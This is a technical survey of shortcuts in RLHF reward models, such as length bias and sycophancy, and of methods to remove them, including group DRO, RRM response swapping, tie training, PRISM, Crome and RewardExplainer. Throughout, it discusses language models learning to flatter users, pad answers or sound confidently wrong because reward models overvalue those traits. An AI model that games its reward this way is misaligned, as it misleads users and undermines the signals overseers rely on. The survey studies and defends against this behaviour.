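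Whether a model should agree with a user depends on whether the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses subtraction problems, where a model should agree with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and disagree with one who believes it is 5. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure agreement separately from truth and count it as sycophancy only on prompts where the user's stance is false. They also prove that, under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers to those prompts earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. A flat bonus for agreement would create that gap, while a flat penalty would lower the reward for agreeing with users who are right.

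Experiments on language models suggest that discouraging a partly valid shortcut can also suppress its valid uses. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often a model adopts a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right. Measures against sycophancy made models less likely to follow either the user or the source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which a direction in a model's activations associated with sycophancy also suppressed agreement with correct users.

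*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for the same problem by taking 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly and adding a tentative hint from the user with the correct answer. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 2 accepted 75.2 percent of these hints but resisted false hints poorly. With the researchers' own method, it accepted 72.1 percent and resisted false hints better. The researchers conclude that training a model simply to distrust users can make it reject true information. None of these experiments involved reward models, but a reward model that penalizes all agreement would push a language model the same way.

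### A length preference that is right on half the prompts

Suppose that annotators always choose the better response in 1,000 pairs. In 500 of them the user wants an explanation, and the longer response is better 80 percent of the time. In the other 500 the user asks a quick factual question, and the longer response is better 50 percent of the time. The reward model can recognize the two kinds of prompt but has no cue to quality except length. In total, 650 pairs are aligned and 350 are conflicting. If a rule guesses at random whenever it has no preference, three possible rules have these accuracies:

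| Rule | Explanations | Factual questions | All pairs | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favor the longer response | 80% | 50% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Favor it for explanations only | 80% | 50% | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Ignore length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy cannot distinguish the first two rules, although a language model trained against the first would learn to pad its answers to factual questions. Worst-group accuracy is no better a guide, because it ranks the rule that ignores length above both others. A developer who chose settings by accuracy on conflicting pairs would end up with that rule and lose the only useful information this reward model has.

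The Bradley-Terry loss distinguishes the first two rules. With one length bonus for all prompts, the best value is log(650/350), or 0.62, which gives an average loss of 0.647. With a separate bonus for each kind of prompt, the best values are 1.39 for explanations and 0 for factual questions, which give an average loss of 0.597. Standard training therefore favors the prompt-dependent rule, as long as the network learns to combine length with the prompt instead of stopping at the simpler general rule.

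The methods from earlier sections would change these two bonuses as follows:

| Training method | Bonus for explanations | Bonus for factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.39 | 0 |
| Conflicting pairs weighted by 1.86 to balance the data | 0.77 | −0.62 |
| Group DRO with aligned and conflicting pairs as groups | 0.77 | −0.62 |
| Group DRO with these groups split by kind of prompt | 0 | 0 |
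| Just-train-twice with λ = 6 and a length-only identification model | −0.41 | −1.79 |
| IRMv1 with the kinds of prompt as environments | 1.39 | 0 |

Balancing removes the average link between length and winning by subtracting the same amount from the length bonuses for explanations and factual answers. The model still prefers longer explanations, though less than it should, and now prefers shorter answers to factual questions, where length did not matter. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes between making a feature uninformative about the label on average and keeping predictions the same when the feature changes. Balancing achieves only the first here.

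Just-train-twice does worse. Any λ above 4 makes the model prefer shorter explanations, and its accuracy on them falls to 20 percent.

Invariant risk minimization gives the right answer here only because the model can recognize the kind of prompt. The penalty is zero when each kind has its own correct bonus, and the same loophole lets a model keep a real shortcut in one domain. With a single length bonus for all prompts, the method would remove the bonus, as it did with the two pools of annotators. Risk extrapolation penalizes even the correct rule, because the rule's loss is 0.50 on explanations and 0.69 on factual questions. The model could equalize the losses by dropping the bonus for explanations or inflating it to about 3.3.

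The prompt-dependent rule isn't a complete solution either. If longer explanations are better only because they contain more detail, the rule still rewards padding.

### Balancing in language tasks

Joshi and colleagues used sentence pairs from MultiNLI to test whether balancing works differently for irrelevant and necessary features. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The necessary feature was word overlap between the sentences, which affects the label but doesn't determine it, because changing a shared word often changes the meaning. They made each feature unrelated to the label by dropping examples, trained a model only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both kinds.

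With the exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same on both kinds of example. But models trained on examples with high word overlap did badly on those with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds need different skills. With high overlap, a model may only need to know that "whole week" means "entire week", but with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Long and short answers could differ in the same way for a reward model, since checking a proof takes different skills from checking a date, in which case balancing the lengths would not teach the model the skill it lacks.

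Removing word overlap from the models' internal representations sharply reduced accuracy on the minority group, while removing the exclamation marks barely changed it. This counts against erasing a feature from a reward model unless the feature is irrelevant.

Low accuracy on conflicting examples can also overstate a model's reliance on a feature. RoBERTa-large was 93.6 percent accurate on MultiNLI sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, and 56.2 percent accurate on such pairs from a specially built test. That test contained constructions that were rare in training, such as the passive voice, so some of its difficulty was unrelated to overlap.

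### Adjusting the length preference to the prompt

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing length as a signal harms a reward model. They trained reward models on WebGPT using Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and compared standard training with two methods for removing length, balancing and ODIN. Balancing makes the length differences between chosen and rejected responses symmetrical. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output.

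Their third option, adaptive length bias mitigation, keeps the length output but lets the prompt decide how much it counts. The total reward is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y),

where q is the quality score, l is the length score and p is a weight computed from the prompt alone. Training pushes l to correlate with the number of tokens and q not to. It also pushes the two outputs to use different directions in the network's representation. Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, while a long one has 0.6 and 1.2. With p = 0.1 the short answer wins by 1.02 to 0.72, and with p = 0.8 the long one wins by 1.56 to 1.16. The method needs no labels saying which prompts call for long answers, because it learns p from the preference pairs.

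| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors on aligned pairs | Errors on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer response won and lowered overall accuracy by three to four points. Patterning's loss on Easy pairs was a similar trade-off. Widely used models can also be overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models trained on data curated against verbosity can prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones.

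Bu and colleagues call the aligned pairs "length-sensitive" and the conflicting ones "length-neutral", but their experiments assign these labels by which response the annotator preferred, not by what the prompt asked for. A request for a detailed explanation counts as length-neutral if the annotator chose the shorter answer. The error rates therefore don't show whether the model learned which prompts call for length. A reward model with a weaker length bonus on every prompt would also make fewer errors than ODIN on aligned pairs and more on conflicting ones, and the experiment has no such baseline. Still, the adaptive method did more than trade accuracy on one type of pair for accuracy on the other. If both types count equally, its accuracy is 61.5 percent, while the other three methods are between 57.9 and 59.2.

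To test the role of the prompt more directly, Bu and colleagues lengthened one response in a pair, shortened the other, and measured how much accuracy depended on which one they had lengthened. They repeated this for four online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The adaptive model depended more on length for forums where human ratings correlated more strongly with length, whereas ODIN depended little on length for any of them. Four forums is a small sample, and forum users may upvote long answers for bad reasons too.

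The adaptive method's gain in accuracy over standard training did not hold in every test. With two other language models as the starting point, its accuracy was slightly lower than that of standard training (63.3 against 64.5 percent, and 62.9 against 63.3). It was also lower on the Stack dataset, at 59.1 against 60.7 percent, though higher on a set of dialogues. The adaptive method beat balancing and ODIN in all these comparisons, so the evidence suggests that it corrects for length with less loss of accuracy than they do, but does not reliably improve accuracy over standard training.

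Bu and colleagues also trained language models against each reward model. Answers averaged 261 tokens with the standard reward model, 125 with balancing, 206 with ODIN and 228 with the adaptive method. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive method's answers to the standard ones in 37 percent of comparisons and the standard ones in 28 percent; the rest were ties. Against the standard answers, ODIN lost slightly more often than it won, and balancing lost by a clear margin. GPT-4o may favor longer answers, but that would not explain why it chose the adaptive method's answers more often than the longer standard ones.

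### Overuse as disagreement with people

If a feature is partly valid, its correlation with the reward cannot show whether the model overuses it. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare the model's judgments with people's on pairs of answers in which one answer exaggerates a feature. They used 100 pairs for each of five features. A language model wrote both answers in each pair so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish them. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

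The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated version. The miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority. A model could have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on many pairs. For example, if people and the model each prefer the more agreeable answer in 50 of 100 pairs, they could agree on all 100 pairs or on none.

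Lists and sycophancy show why both measures are useful. The tested reward models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6 percent of these pairs. For sycophancy, the models preferred the agreeable answer somewhat less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of pairs. They preferred agreeable answers at about the right rate but often in different pairs than people did, as expected for a feature whose value depends on the prompt. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than 50 percent of pairs.

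Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose to 17.3 percent for lists and 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues treat overcorrection formally as one of several possible outcomes of removing a bias. The new pairs taught the reward models that the feature always counts against a response, which is nearly right for vagueness in answers to scientific questions but wrong for lists that people want.

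The human majority is a weak standard for sycophancy in particular. The test questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so usually no fact could settle who was right. Majority voting also hides how divided the judges were, and 100 pairs per feature give only rough estimates.

### Learning how far to trust a feature in a new setting

Bu and colleagues learn the value of length from labelled preferences, which are scarce for new kinds of prompts. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to learn it without labels from the new setting. They call invariant features stable and the others unstable. Their method, stable feature boosting, has four steps:

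1. Train a predictor that uses only stable features.
2. Use it to label examples from the new setting.
3. Measure how the unstable feature relates to these labels, and correct for the labels' errors.
4. Combine the stable and unstable predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting those of the label's base rate.

For preference pairs, the stable predictor would be a length-blind judge of quality. Suppose its labels are right in 75 percent of pairs, and that on a new set of prompts it favors the longer response in 60 percent of them. If a is the accuracy of the labels, the corrected estimate of how often the longer response is better is

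(0.60 + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 70 percent.

The right length bonus for these prompts is then log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. On prompts where the judge favors the longer response half the time, the bonus is zero. The base rate does not affect the bonus because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the method reaches the best possible predictor if the stable features really are stable, predict the label better than chance, and are independent of the unstable features once the label is known. The last condition is a serious difficulty for reward models because it requires the quality judge's mistakes to be unrelated to length. If the judge has an undetected bias toward longer responses, it might favor them in 60 percent of pairs where length is worthless, and the correction would turn this into a confident bonus of 0.85,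 strengthening the shortcut it was supposed to control.

On Colored MNIST, the stable predictor alone reached 70.6 percent accuracy in the test environment. Adaptation raised this to 88.1 percent by learning from unlabelled images that the link between color and label was reversed. A network trained on labelled test images reached 89.9 percent. Adaptation added two to three points on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, while on a medical image dataset all the methods performed about equally well once tuned. Eastwood and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest practical obstacle is the need for a stable, well-calibrated predictor. For reward models, this would mean a predictor that judges quality without relying on length, and having one would already solve most of the problem.

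### Who decides what is spurious

All these methods need a standard for deciding when a model misuses a feature. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. More often, researchers objected that a correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not one a person would use (53), and some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what a developer or user expects of the model, and rarely on the data alone.

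These standards disagree about a reward model that favors answers confirming a user's mistaken belief. The preference may well hold for new annotators, and human judges use agreement with the user when they choose between answers. Such agreement is also relevant if the task is to predict people's choices, but not if it is to recognize accurate answers. Only the concern about harm clearly counts against the preference.

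A stronger objection is that no human preference can be spurious. A reward model exists to predict what people prefer, so if people like long answers, it should learn to favor length, and a developer who removes that is imposing a different taste. This is a good argument for lists, which people preferred even when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the formatting, but it doesn't justify the reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness, where the models' ratings differed from people's preferences more often than not. Developers can correct that without treating any human preference as mistaken.

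The objection is also weaker when annotators lack information. Someone who chose a confident but wrong answer without noticing the error would probably choose differently after learning of it. A developer who lowers the reward for that answer can justify the change by what the annotator would prefer if informed, and can test this by showing annotators the facts and asking them to choose again.

Other people know that an answer is wrong and still prefer it because it agrees with them. Under Shapira and colleagues' definition, such agreement is a failure, but a majority of people could count it as a success. More preference data can't settle which standard to use, so the developer has to choose one.

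## Naming the shortcut or editing the responses instead

Group-robustness methods try to get more out of the preference pairs a developer already has, while the main alternatives add some of the outside knowledge that those pairs can't provide. In some of these alternatives, the developer names a feature and training discourages the reward from following it. In others, the developer creates new pairs whose correct label follows from how they were made. Neither kind needs group labels. DynaCF's style edits were a step in this direction, although they only changed the weights of existing pairs.

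### Swapping responses between prompts

A reward model that has learned to prefer longer responses can rank many pairs without using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training on responses attached to the wrong prompts. It separates a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response fits its prompt, from artifacts, which depend only on the responses. Length, bold type and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" are artifacts.

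Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), combines each preference pair with two others drawn at random. The original prompt then has six candidate responses, two of its own and four foreign ones, which form 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Simple rules label the other 14:

- In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt. That response wins, even if annotators rejected it in the original pair.
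- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt. These are ties, with a target probability of 50 percent.

Each response is preferred in four swapped pairs at its own prompt and rejected in four at other prompts. Any artifact is therefore equally common among the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs, even if nobody has identified it. For example, an error set would miss the stray chat marker in rejected Skywork responses. After swapping, a response with the marker should beat four responses written for other prompts, so penalizing the marker makes those pairs harder to rank correctly.

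The ties act on the artifact more directly. Suppose a reward model can use only a length bonus, and RRM adds 6,000 ties to the 1,000 pairs in which the longer response won 600 times. The best-fitting bonus falls from 0.41 to log(3,600/3,400), or 0.06. But a larger network can avoid this by rewarding length only when a response fits its prompt, which satisfies all the swapped pairs and leaves the bonus in the original pairs at 0.41.

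Liu, Xiong and colleagues started from about 700,000 preference pairs and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained a pairwise ranker, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each response separately. Most swapped pairs were too easy to be useful, so they ran an ordinary ranker on half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. Roughly a third passed, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. This filter resembles how just-train-twice selects its error set, but the new labels come from the swapping rules, so annotators' careless clicks do not affect them.

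Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. It rose in two of the four categories, difficult chat prompts (51.5 to 65.6 percent) and safety (78.5 to 83.9), but fell in reasoning (94.6 to 90.6) and slightly in ordinary chat. The team also used each ranker to label training data for a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, and its average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7 percent, so the ties mattered far less in practice than expected from the length-only calculation.

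A later comparison makes the effect on length less certain. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained ordinary models and RRM on UltraFeedback alone, again with Gemma 2. RRM raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.3 points for a pairwise ranker and 4.3 points for a Bradley-Terry reward model. But the language model trained with the RRM ranker wrote longer answers than the one trained with the ordinary ranker (3,774 versus 3,572 characters).

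The swapping rules have two weaknesses. First, they always label a response to the right prompt as better than one taken from another prompt. If the original response helps with a dangerous request, a generic refusal taken from another prompt would be better. Second, swapping cannot balance sycophancy, because agreement with a user depends on what the user said and does not carry over to a different prompt.

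### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues also use ties, but they keep the prompt fixed and vary the shortcut. Each of their ties is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as an answer and a padded version of it. They pick the winner at random and add the pair to the training data without changing the loss.

This weakens shortcut weights because a random winner makes any preference costly. If a model gives the padded answer a bonus b, the margin on the tie is +b half the time and −b the other half, and the average loss is lowest at b = 0. In the linear theory from the earlier section, the learned weights θ solve Σθ = (2/β)μ, with μ and Σ computed from the feature differences within pairs. If ordinary pairs make up a fraction α of the training data and ties make up the rest, the equation becomes

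( Σ + ((1 − α)/α) · Σ_tie ) θ = (2/β) μ.

The random labels leave μ unchanged because the differences in the ties average to zero. The two responses in a tie have the same quality features, so every entry of Σ_tie that involves quality is zero. The extra term therefore works like a penalty on the size of the shortcut weights only.

Adding 1,000 length ties to the 1,000 ordinary pairs lowers the length-only bonus from 0.41 to 0.20. When the model measures quality wrongly in 20 percent of pairs, the ties lower the formula's length weight from 0.27 to 0.13 and raise its quality weight from 0.67 to 0.69. The quality weight rises because quality now accounts for some of the choices that length used to explain.

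Moya and colleagues tested their theory on hotel comparisons. Ties raised the language model's accuracy from 74.0 to 82.9 percent when the spurious details were unrelated to quality, and from 64.2 to 86.7 percent when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on data like the training set did not fall.

In a hotel profile, a program can change the lobby without changing the price. Ordinary answers are harder to edit this way, because a shorter version may lose a warning that the reader needed. Random labels on such pairs would teach the model that the warning has no value. Moya and colleagues point out that near-ties work much like exact ties, but they have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

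### Choosing the ties

Some ties are more useful for training than others, because training on a pair changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) proposed two ways to choose from a pool of ties. Both begin by training a model on the ordinary pairs.

The method that needs more computation estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much a small amount of training on it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This requires the gradient of each tie, an estimate of the loss's curvature and a separate set of ties on which to measure that reliance. The simpler method ranks ties by the absolute value of their margin, m. A tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0.76 at a margin of 2 and 0.10 at a margin of 0.2. For linear models whose ties vary in the same way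 as the training data, this ranking is provably the best possible on average for a method that uses only the margins.

They tested both ways of choosing ties, by margin and by influence estimate, on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In a hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. In a second task, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4 percent with ties chosen by margin and 59.3 percent with random ones. The influence estimate did about as well as the margin on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task. On artificial data, a small neural reward model did better with 500 ties chosen by margin than with 1,500 random ones.

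Selecting by margin resembles just-train-twice, since a first model's failures determine what the second model trains on. Margin selection has an advantage over an error set because the correct margin on a true tie is zero, so a large margin must be a mistake. That advantage disappears if an edit has damaged the answer. The model may then be correct to give the two versions very different rewards, and margin selection would rank the failed edit first. These experiments used edits that preserve content almost exactly, so they don't show how often this would happen with natural answers.

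### Penalizing listed features

PRISM, by Ye and colleagues, leaves the responses alone and changes the loss. A developer lists features Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, with a way to score each one. A program counts characters and the variety of words, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy and other attributes from 0 to 10. The objective is

minimize −average log σ( margin − λ₁K ) + λ₂ · Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)².

The quantity K compares the two responses in a pair:

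K = Σ_j α_j · exp( −(Φ_j(y⁺) − Φ_j(y⁻))² / ω_j² ),

where the weights α_j sum to one and ω_j sets the scale. K is near 1 when the responses have similar features and near 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it demands a larger margin on pairs that the listed features can't decide, so these pairs count for more in training. The last term penalizes any correlation between the reward and a listed feature across a batch of responses.

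At the published settings, the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the effect. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the first change raises the gradient weight of a pair with zero margin from 0.50 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty can outweigh the benefit of rewarding length. In the 1,000 pairs, a length bonus lowers the average loss by 0.02, while a reward that rose linearly with length would have a correlation of 1 and so a penalty of 0.06 at the end of training.

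PRISM, built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench. Ye and colleagues list 83.6 percent for a standard Bradley-Terry model with the same base, but that model's four category scores average 84.7, so the gain is about three points. On RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy.

On RM-Bench, however, PRISM scored 90.6 percent on Easy and 46.9 percent on Hard, so it still did worse than chance when style favored the wrong answer. Several other models in the same comparison did better on Hard, scoring up to 53.0 percent. Such a gap can remain even when the reward no longer correlates with length, because the penalty pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Training could therefore lower all the rewards on prompts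 that attract long answers, which could bring the overall correlation to zero while the model still preferred the longer answer to each prompt. This may not be what happened, and Markdown, which RM-Bench also varies, could explain part of the gap.

The attributes that GPT-4o rates include creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy. Taken literally, the objective would discourage the reward from tracking helpfulness, which is most of what a reward model should measure.

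*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DIR, a method that penalizes mutual information instead of correlation. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so it would miss a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones. Mutual information covers relationships of any shape. In DIR, a small network is trained to predict the named attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representations of a pair. The reward model is trained to keep preferences predictable while making this attribute unpredictable. Because DIR compares responses within a pair, adding the same amount to all the rewards for a prompt would not lower the penalty.

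But a penalty that completely removed the influence of a partly valid feature would be harmful. In the earlier example with 20 percent wrong labels, the longer response was actually better in 667 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model whose choices are independent of length picks the longer response in only 500, so it must misrank at least 167 pairs even if it can judge quality perfectly. The strength of the penalty determines how close training gets to this independence.

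Two other methods edit a finished reward model without retraining it. Mechanistic reward shaping, from *One Bias After Another*, uses a small labelled set to weaken a chosen bias in the model's internal representation. SteerRM does something similar for formatting. Both need few resources to try on an existing model, but a developer has to know which bias to look for.

### Describing quality instead of the shortcut

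Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, specifies what makes an answer good, so nobody has to name a shortcut. Possible shortcuts are endless, but the qualities that matter for a particular question may be few. For each prompt, a language model names a few criteria of quality, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one criterion at a time, and the better version becomes the chosen response. Crome also adds pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.

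Srivastava and colleagues compared the three approaches with the same base model and preference data. For Bradley-Terry reward models, RewardBench accuracy was 79.1 percent with standard training, 83.5 with RRM and 85.5 with Crome. For pairwise rankers, the figures were 81.2, 82.5 and 87.8. On 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, the ordinary ranker got 63.5 percent right, RRM 67.7 and Crome 83.2. On RewardBench 2, however, Crome scored below the ordinary ranker on mathematics (61.8 against 63.9 percent) and on following precise instructions (31.9 against 33.8).

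Much of the outside knowledge in Crome comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the criteria and the new answers. When the weaker Gemma 3 wrote them, pairwise accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2 percent instead of 87.8. The trained ranker did better on RewardBench than Gemini, so it did more than copy Gemini's rankings. It could still inherit mistakes in the criteria. For example, if the criteria include a confident tone, Crome will create pairs that reward confidence.

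Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also avoid naming a shortcut in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, but they add no new pairs or criteria. Their method divides the network's representation of a response into a causal part and a non-causal part. The reward depends only on the causal part, which training also keeps small. A second network is trained to predict the preferred response from the non-causal part, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. Yang, Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

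There is no clear reason why this division should separate length from quality. Length predicts which response people chose, so training to remove preference information from the non-causal part would push length into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. The limit on the causal part's size favors features that predict a lot for the space they take up, and a shortcut can be such a feature. The two-worlds argument applies fully because the method receives only the prompts, responses and choices. The method's success on some datasets may depend on quality being the stronger and more compact signal in them.

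### What the results can and cannot rank

| Method | What someone must know or have | What changes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Which prompt each response answers | Training pairs | RewardBench | 80.6% → 84.2% |
| PRISM | A list of features and a way to score them | Loss | RewardBench | 84.7% → 87.8% |
| Tie training | Edits that change the shortcut but not quality | Training pairs | Hotels, correlation reversed | 64.2% → 86.7% |
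| Selective tie learning | The same, and a pool of ties | Choice of ties | Hotels, correlation reversed, 500 ties | 74.6% with random ties, 92.1% with chosen ones |
| Crome | A language model that can describe quality | Training pairs | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% → 85.5% |
| Factored representation | Nothing about the shortcut | Internal representation | Mathematics and dialogue | Higher accuracy than earlier methods |
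| DIR | A named attribute for each pair | Internal representation | RewardBench, RM-Bench and chat tests | Better than earlier debiasing methods |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | A named bias and a few labelled examples | Finished model | Tests for that bias | Smaller bias |
| SteerRM | That formatting is the problem | Finished model | RM-Bench Hard | About 14 points at best |

The table's scores cannot be used to rank the methods. Ye and colleagues list PRISM at 87.8 percent and RRM at 84.2, but PRISM is a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3 and RRM is a pairwise ranker based on Gemma 2. Standard training on the Llama base reached 84.7 percent, slightly above RRM's result. The hotel tasks are even less comparable, because the researchers chose the shortcut and made it strong. Only the comparison of standard training, RRM and Crome holds the base model and data fixed, and Crome's developers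 ran it. When they gave RRM up to 50 percent more data to compensate for Crome's rewriting step, Crome kept a similar lead.

None of these experiments includes just-train-twice or invariant risk minimization, so they don't show whether naming a shortcut works better than inferring groups. The closest comparison is with patterning, which performed about as well as SteerRM on RM-Bench Hard.

### Finding a name for the shortcut

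RRM seems most likely to catch a shortcut that nobody has named, as long as the shortcut lies in the responses and not in their relation to the prompt. Tie training may do the same if it builds its ties from other prompts, as Moya and colleagues suggest when the shortcut is unknown. Crome can catch an unnamed shortcut that conflicts with the language model's criteria, including some shortcuts that depend on the prompt. For instance, if accuracy is a criterion, an answer that corrects a user's mistake should beat one that repeats it. PRISM, DIR, mechanistic reward shaping and SteerRM can correct only what someone has listed, though a correction may also affect related features.

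For these methods, automated discovery could supply the list. The search in *UNMASK* looked for features that predict the label in the data. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, look instead for features that move the scores of a particular reward model. Their system, published in September 2026, trains a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another. It works as follows:

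1. The explainer proposes behaviors that the higher-scoring response shows more strongly, such as restating the user's situation.
2. Another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edits. A proposal passes if the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second.
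4. The explainer trains to prefer proposals that pass over those that fail.

Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed both checks, compared with 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's. Most of these plausible explanations were therefore unconfirmed, which is a good reason not to rely on a language model's guesses alone.

He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious habits: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding neighboring topics, sounding decisive and quoting precise uncertainty. A developer might have thought of padding, but probably not of adding neighboring topics. A sample this small will miss rare shortcuts, since a feature present in 1 percent of pairs has only a 39 percent chance of appearing at least once among 50. The search also had some prior guidance, because the explainer's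 training data included examples built around known reward-model biases.

They then inserted these habits into rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward model on the new pairs. The model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data reached 76.2 percent, so the discovered habits account for only 2.5 points of the gain. For the other two reward models, the advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 and 0.4 points.

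Passing the check shows that a behavior raises the reward, but not that it shouldn't raise it. For example, stating uncertainty precisely is a virtue when the numbers are honest. He and colleagues relied on a language model for much of the work of separating biases from real quality. Always placing a habit in the rejected response also risks the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues found with lists. Treating the edited pairs as ties would be a gentler way to use the same discoveries. The rewriting step already produces pairs that differ mainly in one behavior and measures how much each edit changes the reward. Selective tie learning would start with the pairs where that change is largest, but people would first have to check that the edits hadn't changed the quality of the answers.

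## Testing whether a shortcut has been removed

The case for group-robustness methods depends on developers being able to tell whether a method has worked. Most trials so far have measured a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses collected beforehand. These responses form the audit distribution. A language model trained against the reward model soon writes different responses, which form the policy-induced distribution ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model in training). A correction can improve accuracy on the audit distribution and still make the language model's responses worse.

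### How optimization changes the answers

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. The best language model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π_ref is the model before training. Because the reward enters through an exponential, a rare answer with a slightly higher reward can become the most common one.

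Suppose that β is 0.1 and the starting model gives three kinds of answer to a factual question. The short, careful answers are the best, but the reward model adds a bonus of 1.0 for length. A correction then removes this bonus:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Original reward | Share after training on it | Corrected reward | Share after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 50% | 2.0 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 15% |
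| Short and careful | 49% | 1.1 | 0.01% | 1.1 | 40% |
| Short, confident and wrong | 1% | 1.5 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 45% |

One test uses random pairs of the starting model's answers, leaving out pairs in which both answers are of the same kind. The correction raises accuracy on this test from 2 to 96 percent, because nearly all the pairs compare a long careful answer with a short careful one. But it also raises the share of wrong answers after training from about 0.01 to 45 percent, because the reward model already overvalued confidence and the length bonus had kept this from affecting the trained model's answers.

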